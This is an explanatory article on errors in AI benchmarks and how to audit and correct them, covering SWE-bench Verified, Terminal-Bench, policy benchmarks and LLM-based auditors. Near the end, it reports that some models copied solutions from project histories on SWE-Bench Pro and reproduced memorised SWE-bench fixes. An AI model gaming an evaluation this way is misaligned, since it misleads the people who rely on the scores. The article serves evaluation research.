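*HLE-Verified* has a category for questions that later theoretical results have invalidated. This fault was not the most common one in any of the five subjects analysed, as one would expect of a recent exam made up largely of science and mathematics. Answers to questions about populations, office-holders or records should become outdated much faster.

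### Dating, refreshing or removing changeable facts

Different ways of handling expired answers produce different scores. The table continues the example of 1,000 questions. For the dated version, each model is assumed to know 40 of the 50 older facts.

| Treatment of the 50 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| Add a date to each question | 80.0% | 81.9% |
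| Refresh the reference answers | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Remove the questions | 80.0% | 82.0% |

Adding a date to a question, as in "Which country had the largest population in 2020?", keeps the answer fixed, so a newer model isn't penalised for knowing what happened later. But the question now tests knowledge of the past, and the models must answer the reworded version. A date also doesn't help when sources disagree. One MMLU question asks how corrupt Ethiopians perceived their political parties to be in 2013, and Gema and colleagues found one source that supports the reference answer and another that conflicts with it.

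Refreshing the answers is the only one of these remedies that tests current knowledge. It keeps the wording, so researchers can re-score old outputs, but they need to decide what the score should measure. A model that answered "China" in 2021 was right at the time. Researchers need the answer that was correct when the model responded to judge whether it answered well, and today's answer to judge whether it is still useful. Refreshing also takes continual work, and every update creates another version that researchers have to name when they report a score.

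Removing questions whose answers can change takes the least work and gives the most stable ranking. However, the benchmark can then no longer show that a model's knowledge is out of date, which may be what a user wants to know. It also has fewer questions, although losing 50 of 1,000 hardly increases the sampling error.

A benchmark can also supply the facts with the question, as the tax benchmarks do. One of their cases includes a law allowing a $2,000 exemption per person, so the right answer stays the same even if the law changes. This works only if the supplied text is complete. Xiao and Cai found a LegalBench question that left out the tax rates needed to answer it, so a model could answer reliably only if it had already learned the rates.

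Supplying the facts or removing those that can change is probably the best way to compare how well models reason, because a model's training date then matters less. Comparing what models know about the present requires updating the answers and dating each score.

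## Faulty tasks and tests in benchmarks for coding and computer agents

An agent works on a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Many different end results can be correct, so benchmarks for agents usually run test code on the result rather than compare it with a single reference answer.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four components that together determine whether an agent passes a task: the instructions, the environment (the files, software and computing resources available to the agent), a reference program that solves the task, and the test code. A task can be faulty even if each component looks reasonable, because two of them may be inconsistent. The instructions for one task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, require a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures,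 but the test code checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instructions therefore fails.

This task has no wrong label to replace. If the test were changed to accept SMILES, the agents' existing answers could be re-scored, but changing the instructions to ask for names would require running the agents again.

### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

SWE-bench, from 2023, is the best-studied benchmark of this kind. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real problem report and a copy of the project's code from before the developers resolved the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent edits the code without seeing the tests, which come mostly from the developers' own fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others already pass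 and must still pass afterward.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which a tool that draws diagrams of Python code should show the types the code declares. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that doesn't use it fails with an import error.

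Tests can also accept a wrong solution. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the plotting library seaborn, in which a curve-fitting function should handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The original test covers only the case where both have missing values. One agent's patch passed this test but fails when only x has a missing value, because it removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the remaining lists differ in length.

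### How OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three of them independently rated each task on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from any of the three was enough to exclude the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other problems too, OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks, which it concedes was probably too many. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

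With the best open-source agent software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the verified subset. Some of that rise could come from easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of the verified ones would take a developer more than an hour. However, OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks with similar estimated working times. This is good evidence that the screening removed many unfair tasks, though working time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

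The screening paid much less attention to lenient tests. Developers could report them in a free comment, but no rating asked about them.

### Stronger tests and a repaired log parser

Yu and colleagues looked for lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks. They gave GPT-4o the problem report, the existing tests and the project's code, and had it write additional tests. They ran these on the developers' fix and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

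They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 verified tasks and 23 of the 300 in Lite, with some tasks in both sets. Of the 584 patches that had passed the tests for those 26 verified tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. For the 23 Lite tasks, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong.

They also found a fault in the code that SWE-bench uses to read test names and results from logs. Some log entries run over two lines, and in one task from the web framework Django, the code recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected the test lists of 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but most didn't change any results. After repairing the code, Yu and colleagues identified 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite that had originally passed.

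With both corrections, 169 patches in Verified and 176 in Lite no longer passed. That is an average of about four patches per entry, or 0.8 percentage points on Verified and 1.3 on Lite. The ranks changed for 11 of 45 entries in Verified and 18 of 44 in Lite. Because the average loss was small, most of these changes were probably between entries with nearly equal scores. Amazon's Q Developer agent, which had been alone in first place on Verified, now shared it with another agent, devlo.

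### The faults that remained

OpenAI returned to SWE-bench Verified when progress slowed. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
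| Tests require unstated details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

An example of the second kind is a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The developers' fix solved three problems and came with tests for all three, but the task describes only one.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and agents do pass some of them. An agent that failed them all could score at most 83.6%, close to the top score at the time. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI attributes to training data. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the developers' fixes in training. One Django task tests for a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't require. GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter in its written reasoning, along with the version of Django that introduced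 it.

Overly strict tests can therefore favour a model that has memorised the developers' fix over one that writes its own correct fix, which the tests reject. This kind of systematic error can reverse a ranking, although OpenAI didn't recalculate any rankings.

Neither of the two audits of SWE-bench Verified gives the total number of faulty tasks, because each examined only one kind of result. Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed, so their corrections mostly lower scores. OpenAI examined tasks that a model often failed, where corrections would mostly raise scores.

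OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a pipeline of AI agents, with a human making the final judgment, classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The best models already scored 80.3%, so by that estimate at least 10 of those points must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests probably account for some of those points, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

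### Cross-checking the components of a task

Human audits like these are slow and expensive. BenchGuard, a program by Tu and colleagues, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference program, test code and environment in one prompt. The model works out what the instructions require and checks the other three components against those requirements. It then merges duplicate findings and reports each fault with the lines that show it. Auditing 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15.

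In ScienceAgentBench, this turned up one fault in each of 12 tasks, out of 102, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all 12. Nine subject experts had helped validate the benchmark before its release. In one faulty task, the agent must analyse a file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference program reads a different file recorded at 100 hertz.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, gives a better estimate of how many faults BenchGuard misses, because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 questions. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of them, and the five models together found 20. But the five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, which people still have to sort through.

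Some of the extra findings are useful. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that aren't mentioned in the instructions. All five models reported this, but the experts had not. Tu and colleagues did not recalculate any rankings, but they cite another team's results in which correcting ScienceAgentBench raised some models' scores and lowered others.

### Leaderboards without the flagged tasks

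Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recalculated rankings in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. One agent collects a benchmark's files, and a second, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects each task. The second agent must judge whether most of a group of five competent developers, given only the instructions, would write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is major if the instructions leave out information that no expertise could supply. It is minor if a competent developer could find or work out what is missing with some effort, such as by searching the project's history.

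The auditor can check the task files alone or together with records of agents' attempts. Using only the files, it found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% in safety benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, it was 4.2%.

Wang and colleagues compared the audit with repairs to Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The maintainers had proposed the repairs, which addressed 21 separate issues, without seeing the audit. An audit with Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of the 21 issues, or 17 counting partial matches. In one task, the agent sets up a virtual machine running Windows 3.11, but the test sends keystrokes through a connection at an exact file path that the instructions don't give.

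Human reviewers also checked a sample of the findings. They fully agreed with 73% of the 56 major findings based on task files, and with 92% of the 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified that also drew on agents' attempts.

Wang and colleagues then removed flagged tasks from the two leaderboards. The strict variant excludes tasks with major or minor faults, and the conservative variant excludes only those with major faults. The numbers of remaining tasks in the table are inferred from the published percentages. The correlations use the published rank changes for the original top 15 entries on SWE-bench Verified and the top 12 on Terminal-Bench 2.

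| Leaderboard | Tasks left | Top score | Correlation with original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, original | 500 | 79.2% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, conservative | 464 | 84.1% | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified, strict | about 400 | 90.8% | 0.52 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, original | 89 | 82.2% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2, conservative | 73 | 87.7% | 0.90 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, strict | 61 | 90.8% | 0.22 |

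The leader does not change in any of the four recalculations, and the top three on SWE-bench Verified also stay the same. Some lower entries move a long way under the strict variant. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent from the company EPAM falls from 5th to 13th, and one from Sonar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 15th to 7th. EPAM's agent had solved 384 of the 500 tasks and Sonar's 374. The strict variant removes about 34 of the tasks that EPAM's agent had passed and only about 22 of those that Sonar's had passed, so Sonar's agent now leads EPAM's by about two tasks.

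The strict variant gives EPAM no credit for its 34 passes, which is hard to justify. A minor fault is by definition one that a competent developer can overcome, so an agent that passes such a task may have worked out what the developers wanted. The conservative variant is easier to defend and changes the order much less. Many of these entries have scores too close to separate, as Huang found for the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, and removing 100 tasks at random would also reorder some of them.

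Another concern is that the auditor could see agents' attempts and might look harder for faults in tasks that an agent had failed. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified passed only about 6 of the 36 tasks with major faults, but 84% of the rest. Either broken tasks or a biased auditor would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the additional faults were not confined to failed attempts, so bias is less likely to explain all of them.

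The conservative variant may also miss many faulty tasks. It removes 36 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI's engineers found about 82 faulty ones. However, the auditor flagged both tasks that OpenAI describes in detail, without having seen OpenAI's post.

### Removing tasks or repairing them

Removing tasks that agents usually fail makes a benchmark easier, so a rise in every score isn't evidence that the old scores were unfair. Removing faulty tasks can also change what the benchmark covers, because if they are concentrated in a few projects, the other projects gain weight. In SWE-bench Verified, Django and SymPy account for 83% of the wrong patches that Yu and colleagues' new tests exposed.

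Agents in the old runs followed the faulty instructions, so the only way to find out how they would do with clear instructions is to repair the tasks and re-run the agents.

Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026 and released version 2.1. Nine tasks depended on something outside the benchmark that had changed, such as a file on the internet. Eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for output from a different database system.

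Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the old and new versions and found that scores rose by up to 12 points but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The recalculated leaderboards show lower correlations, but they aren't quite comparable because they cover only the top entries, where small changes affect the ranking more. The repaired version gives better evidence about the effect of faulty tasks, because it keeps all 89 tasks and the agents work from the corrected instructions.

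The software around a model can change its score more than the repairs do. Buchanan and colleagues found that running the same OpenAI model in a different agent program lowered its score by as much as 29.9 points, and that a larger budget for each task closed the gap. The order at the top of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard is also uncertain, because GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program scores 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable in Claude Code scores 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

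Terminal-Bench 4.0 introduced version numbers that show whether old results can still be used. A change in the first number means that the tasks, instructions or resources have changed, so agents must run again. If only the second number changes, re-grading the old outputs is enough. A change in the third number leaves old scores valid. Version 4.0 required new runs because it repaired 19 tasks, removed 8 and gave agents eight hours for every task.

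### Benchmarks that apply written policies

Some benchmarks test whether a system can apply written rules, such as tax law or an employer's procedures. Xiao and Cai audited nine of them by tracing reference answers to the rules, running the reference programs, and testing the scoring code with specially constructed answers. They selected many of the cases by hand, so they report no overall share of faulty tasks. They also did not measure how many known faults their method finds.

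Two of the benchmarks involve agents, and both have tests that are too lenient. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the test allows 24 hours. In TheAgentCompany, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget is large enough. Replies with the correct total got full credit even when they were wrong about the budget. Xiao and Cai wrote these replies themselves, so it isn't known how often real agents get credit for such replies.

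To measure the effect on rankings, they re-scored unchanged answers from three models on benchmarks that don't involve agents. The re-scoring included the corrected tax answers in RuleArena and the repaired number-reading code in LegalBench.

| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, original (of 300) | 209 | 241 | 195 |
| RuleArena Tax, corrected | 224 | 261 | 220 |
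| LegalBench tax cases, original (of 96) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| LegalBench tax cases, corrected | 91 | 87 | 88 |
| ConditionalQA, original | 58.6% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| ConditionalQA, corrected | 58.6% | 47.9% | 47.2% |

The order of the models stays the same on RuleArena Tax. It changes on LegalBench, but the original scores were too low to rank the models, and the corrected scores differ by only four answers.

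ConditionalQA's scoring code leaves a question out of the average if a model's file has no answer for it. Gemma had no valid entry for 53 of 285 questions, so its original score covers only the other 232. Counting missing answers as zero moves Gemma from almost level with Haiku to last place. Many of the missing answers may come from badly formatted output, so the correct ranking depends partly on whether following the format is part of the task.

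Faulty reference answers can also affect a model's own answers. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, supplies some intermediate amounts as solved steps. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and gave the models the published amounts, corrected amounts or none. Haiku got 50 cases right with the published amounts, 68 with the corrected ones and all 69 with none.

### ELT-Bench-Verified

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can move data from several sources into a warehouse and reshape it into tables. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran an existing agent program, SWE-Agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent built 46 of the 203 required tables correctly, compared with 2 for the same program with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

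They then audited the 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables with at least one column that didn't match the reference. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to reconstruct the query behind each of the 660 mismatched columns, and a data engineer reviewed every result. For 30 columns, no reasonable query gave the reference values. Benchmark errors affected 82.7% of the tasks but caused only 33.0% of the column mismatches. The first figure is much higher because a task had about eight mismatched columns on average, and a single benchmark error was enough for the task to be counted.

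Zanoli and colleagues removed the 30 columns and changed the scoring code to accept equivalent formats, such as different ways of writing true and false. They left ambiguous descriptions unchanged because they think agents should be able to handle some uncertainty. With these changes, the same agent's score rose from 22.7% to 32.5%.

Part of that rise may be specific to this agent, because Zanoli and colleagues examined only its failures and based the new scoring rules on its output formats. An agent that writes its values differently could gain less. Columns that looked correct but passed by mistake would also still pass. Scoring several agents with the revised code would show whether their order changes.

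## Testing the corrections themselves

Most auditors can't check every result and have to choose which ones to examine. Zanoli and colleagues, for example, examined only one agent's failures. Such choices can bias both the reported error rate and the new ranking.

### Which items the auditors check

Checking only flagged items leaves the error rate among the others unknown. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and the closer reviews covered only those. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, or 34% of the benchmark. If 10% of the other 445 tasks were also broken, the true share would be 40%. On ImageNet, experts found errors in 16% of the photographs that an algorithm had not flagged.

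Choosing items to audit because strong systems fail them can also bias the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited tasks that its o3 model often failed, and the research group Epoch AI looked for faults among the 85 tasks that the top five entries had all failed. A system can't lose credit when auditors correct an item it failed, so audits like these can only raise the scores of the systems used to choose the items.

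Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has 20 wrong reference answers. System A answers ten of these 20 items correctly and gives the wrong reference answer on the other ten. System B does the reverse.

| Items checked and corrected | A's marks on the 20 items | B's marks on the 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| All 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the ten that A failed | 20 | 0 |

Checking only A's failures gives A an extra 20 marks over B (2 percentage points), although a full correction would not change the gap.

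### Language models as checkers

The same thing happens if A checks the labels by flagging items where its answer differs from the reference. It never flags the ten items where it made the same mistake as the annotators, and a related model might miss many of them too.

Flagging questions where models disagree with the answer key also misses many faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a test in which Gérard and colleagues flagged a clinical pharmacology question when two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The published percentages correspond to finding 6 of 17 flawed questions and wrongly flagging 5 of 70 sound ones.

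A checker's accuracy can make it look far better than it is. SAQUET, a program that checks exam questions against 19 writing rules, matched human experts' judgments on 94.1% of its decisions. But most questions break few rules, and Moore and Diana calculate that a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93.1%. A model's stated confidence is also no substitute for measuring its errors. Tu and colleagues warn that BenchGuard's confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities and that experts still need to judge its findings.

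Re-running a benchmark's own reference program isn't an independent check either. When Xiao and Cai re-ran the program that computes OpenExempt's intermediate amounts, it reproduced the published values, including the inconsistent ones.

Some benchmarks allow a stronger check. In *Vero* (2026), agents must write software that provably meets a formal specification, and can also submit a machine-checked proof that a task is faulty. The proof can show that the reference program violates the specification, that no program could satisfy one of the requirements, or that several requirements can be met individually but not all together. Such a proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can't show that a consistent specification requires the wrong thing. Most benchmarks have no formal specification, so they can't be checked this way.

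### Filtering compared with random removal

Removing flawed items makes a benchmark smaller, and a smaller benchmark can produce a different ranking by chance. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, controlled for this by also removing the same number of questions at random. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and used language models to look for three kinds of flaw:

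- **Contamination:** the question appears online.
- **Shortcuts:** a model can guess the answer from the options alone, without working out what the question was.
- **Writing errors:** the question breaks rules from a 19-rule rubric that educators use, such as having only one right answer and plausible wrong ones.

They then ranked ten models on all the questions, on the questions left after removing each kind of flaw, and on random selections of the same size, averaged over 100 draws. The ranking changed when they removed questions with two or more writing errors, but not when they removed contaminated questions or questions with shortcuts. The table shows the top six models, with ranks in brackets. The other four kept their places.

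| Model | All questions | Random selection | Two or more writing errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 91.6% (1) | 95.8% (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 90.8% (3) | 93.7% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 90.9% (2) | 96.1% (1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 95.3% (3) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5) | 87.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 86.8% (6) | 92.7% (5) |

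The ranking's Spearman correlation with the original is 0.927 after filtering and 0.986 after random removal. Balepur and colleagues confirmed with a permutation test that filtering changed the ranking more than chance would. The change is still modest, since only three pairs of adjacent systems swap places compared with random removal, and the new leader is ahead by only 0.3 points.

These six models also score higher on the random selections than on the full set. A plain random draw would leave their average score about the same, so the draws probably took as many questions from each benchmark as the filter had left. That would be a good design, because the filter changes the mix of benchmarks. For example, it removes HellaSwag completely, since every question sampled from it breaks at least two rules.

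Even this control can't show that the writing errors caused the change. Moore, who also worked on BenchMarker, and Diana point out that the remaining questions may differ in content and difficulty. They think repairing the questions, keeping the same coverage and retesting every model would give stronger evidence.

The choice of judge is another possible cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rises from third place to first, agreed best with human annotators on writing errors overall, so it was probably the judge for some of the 19 rules. If it tends to label a question badly written when it is likely to answer it incorrectly, the filter would raise its score. Repeating the filter with judges from companies that have no model in the ranking would test this.

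### Repairs that add faults

Balepur and colleagues also told three models which writing errors the judges had found in questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and asked them to fix the questions.

| Model making the repairs | Two or more errors, before | Two or more errors, after | No errors, after | Gained a new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
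| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The repairs helped overall, but more than half of the revised questions had an error that the original did not. Some of these new errors may be false alarms. If a judge checked a perfect question against 19 rules and wrongly reported a violation of each rule 5% of the time, independently, the question would have a 62% chance of being flagged at least once. Human reviewers would need to compare the two versions of each question to find out how many of the new errors are real.

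MMLU-Pro, for example, revised MMLU and made the exam harder by using language models to add options that were meant to be wrong. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the reference answer is "zero". A model added the option "does not change", which means the same thing. According to BenchMarker's judges, the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%.

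A repair can also change what a question tests. Moore and Diana describe a pilot in which a language model revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Reviewers found 17 of the revised questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 kept the intended content. In another study they review, ten outside evaluators saw no significant overall difference between the original and revised questions, while four of the study's authors preferred the revisions. The authors' preference may not be bias, because they had also been trained to rate consistently, but it is a good reason not to tell reviewers which version is which.

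Correcting only part of an error can make a correct answer wrong. Xiao and Cai found a reference program for a tax case that counted the taxpayer's father twice as a dependent and left out the taxpayer. Each exemption was $2,000, so the total of $4,000 was still correct. Removing the double count without adding the taxpayer would lower the total to $2,000.

### Faults in the audit's own code

An audit can also fail without changing the benchmark, if its code doesn't do what the auditors intended. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented such a failure in their own work in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested five safety benchmarks with two small language models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They altered the format, wording or meaning of each question, reasoning that a sound benchmark's scores should change more with meaning than with format or wording. They then divided the average score change caused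 by new meaning by the larger of the changes caused by new format and new wording, so a high ratio suggests a sound benchmark.

They group the faults they found into five failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Alterations that never reach the scorer | The scoring code ignored new option labels, so the "altered" prompts were identical to the originals |
| Unreadable answers | The code could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong |
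| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules | On CrowS-Pairs, a bias test, Mistral's 0.99 looked very fair but meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype |
| Broken pairing | Treating a question's original and altered scores as unrelated made the error bars unreliable |
| A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark | BBQ, another bias test, expects a fair model to keep its answer when the social group changes, but the ratio rewards change |

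The first failure is the hardest to notice. The option labels were changed to test whether a model depends on the format, but the new labels went into a data field that only the older prompt-building code read. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of these changes affected the prompts that the new scoring code used, so an unchanged score could be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't depend on the format. Checking the older code would have missed the problem, because only 0.2% and 1.8% of the changes had no effect there.

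While repairing this fault, Li and colleagues introduced another. On ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognise toxic text, the new code looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the code fell back on the more common label every time. Changes to format and wording therefore had no effect on the score, while changes to meaning moved it by 0.2 because they altered the reference label. The formula never divides by less than 0.01, so the bug would have produced a ratio of 20, which is an excellent result. Li and colleagues noticed the bug only when they inspected the model's probabilities.

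This is one case study of two models and 200 questions per benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. Li and colleagues recommend that every audit publish a record of its bugs. For each bug, the record should include how the auditors found it, what the wrong numbers looked like, whether a repair had introduced it, how much fixing it changed the result, and a test that fails on the old code.

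### An audit procedure with numbers

The procedure below guards against most of these problems. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, system B leads system A by 10 marks, and an algorithm has flagged 100 items as suspicious.

The auditors check all 100 flagged items and another 200 drawn at random from the remaining 900. They mix the two sets so that reviewers can't tell which items the algorithm flagged, as Northcutt and colleagues did when experts reviewed ImageNet. Gema and colleagues also drew random samples for MMLU, and Zhou and colleagues did so for BIRD.

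Two people judge each item independently, without seeing any system's output, and a third settles disagreements. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro came close to this: five engineers judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. Jin and Zhu's reviewers also worked independently, but they could see the program's argument for each error. At 67 seconds per judgment, the pace of the ImageNet experts, two reviews of 300 items would take about 11 hours, though difficult exam questions would take much longer.

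Suppose the reviewers reach these verdicts:

| | Checked | Wrong | Uncertain | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Random sample of the rest | 200 | 8 | 4 | 188 |

In the random sample, 4% of the reference answers are wrong, which suggests about 36 errors among the 900 unflagged items. The 95% Wilson interval is 2.0% to 7.7%, or 18 to 69 items. Adding the 60 errors found among the flagged items gives an estimated error rate of 9.6% for the whole benchmark, with an interval of 7.8% to 12.9%. Auditing only the flagged items would have given 6.0%.

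Uncertain items stay in a separate category because forcing a verdict on them would create new errors. If every uncertain item were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 12.4%. *HLE-Verified* also has an uncertain category, and Xiao and Cai keep unresolved findings separate from corrections. In PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's actions broke a policy, they found 60 groups of test items with identical inputs but conflicting labels. If identical inputs must have the same answer, at least 61 labels are wrong, but the items don't show which ones.

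The auditors correct an item if the evidence supports one particular answer. If it supports none, they reword the question or remove it. Xiao and Cai say that scores calculated after removing items should come with the original and remaining item counts. Suppose that all 68 wrong answers can be corrected and that the 14 uncertain items stay in the benchmark with their old answers.

Before re-scoring any systems, the auditors test the scoring code by submitting the old answer key as if it were a system's output. The old key should now score 932 out of 1,000. If it still scores 1,000, the code is reading the old file, the same kind of fault as altered prompts that never reach the scorer. After this test, the auditors re-score every system, or re-run every system if any questions have new wording. Jin and Zhu re-ran all 16 of their systems, while Zanoli and colleagues re-scored only one agent.

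The results for A and B might look like this:

| Version | A's marks minus B's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | −10 | – |
| 60 flagged errors corrected | +15 | – |
| All errors corrected (estimate) | +6 | −12 to +24 |
| 60 flagged errors removed | +2 | – |
| 60 random items removed | −9 | −14 to −5 |

Correcting the flagged errors shifts the gap by 25 marks, so an audit of only the flagged items would turn B's published 10-mark lead into a 15-mark lead for A. Suppose that, among the 8 errors in the random sample, correcting three shifts the gap by one mark each toward B, correcting one shifts it by one mark toward A, and correcting the other four doesn't change it. That is a net 2 marks toward B in 200 items, or about 9 in 900. The best estimate with every error corrected is therefore −10 + 25 − 9 = 6 marks in A's favour. B's published lead is no longer credible, but the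 interval includes zero, so it isn't clear that A is better.

The last two rows test whether removing 60 items at random could have reversed the order. If exactly one of the two systems is marked right on 90 items, B would usually still lead by 5 to 14 marks after the removal, so the smaller number of items doesn't explain the reversal. BenchMarker has the clearest published example of this control.

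With more systems, the auditors should report an interval for each rank. They can redraw the items at random many times, repeat the whole calculation each time, and give the range of places that each system takes in 95% of the draws. Both A and B would probably get a range of first to second. Xu and colleagues similarly used repeated draws on SWE-bench Verified, but did not correct the tasks. As an alternative, the US standards agency, NIST, has published a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item and the uncertainty of the scores. NIST tested it on 22 language models.

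### Version numbers, official guidance and retirement

The corrected benchmark needs a new version number. Otherwise, different answer keys will share one name, as the five versions of the Loghub-2.0 templates do. The benchmark also needs a change log with the old answer, the new answer and the reason for each change. Xiao and Cai's collection of corrections lists each revision by benchmark component and source version, with the evidence for it.

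Official guidance covers some of these steps. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring advanced AI, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible, checking automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and reporting scores with intervals. It also advises evaluators who find a problem to document it, decide whether to re-run the affected parts, and record what they changed.

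NAAIMES also suggests three-part version numbers, in which the first number marks a major design change, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. This numbering could make a correction look minor even when it changes scores drastically, as a bug fix did in LegalBench. Terminal-Bench's numbering is more useful for corrections because it shows whether old results can still be used.

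The NAAIMES guidance is for evaluators who use existing benchmarks, so it includes little about correcting an answer key or withdrawing a benchmark. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document of voluntary practices whose first draft appeared in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March. For benchmark makers, *BetterBench* (2024) offers criteria for five stages of a benchmark's life and applies them to 24 benchmarks.

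The organisations that publish scores often decide when to stop using a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because models had seen the solutions in training. It got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of tasks or their solutions from memory, which better tests would not prevent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI stopped recommending that benchmark. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

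The error estimate can also help with this decision. In the example, 700 items remain unchecked, and at a 4% error rate about 28 of them are wrong. By the 2e bound, these errors could still shift the gap between two systems by up to 5.6 points. If the leading systems are closer together than that, the maintainers need to either check more items before ranking those systems or replace the benchmark.
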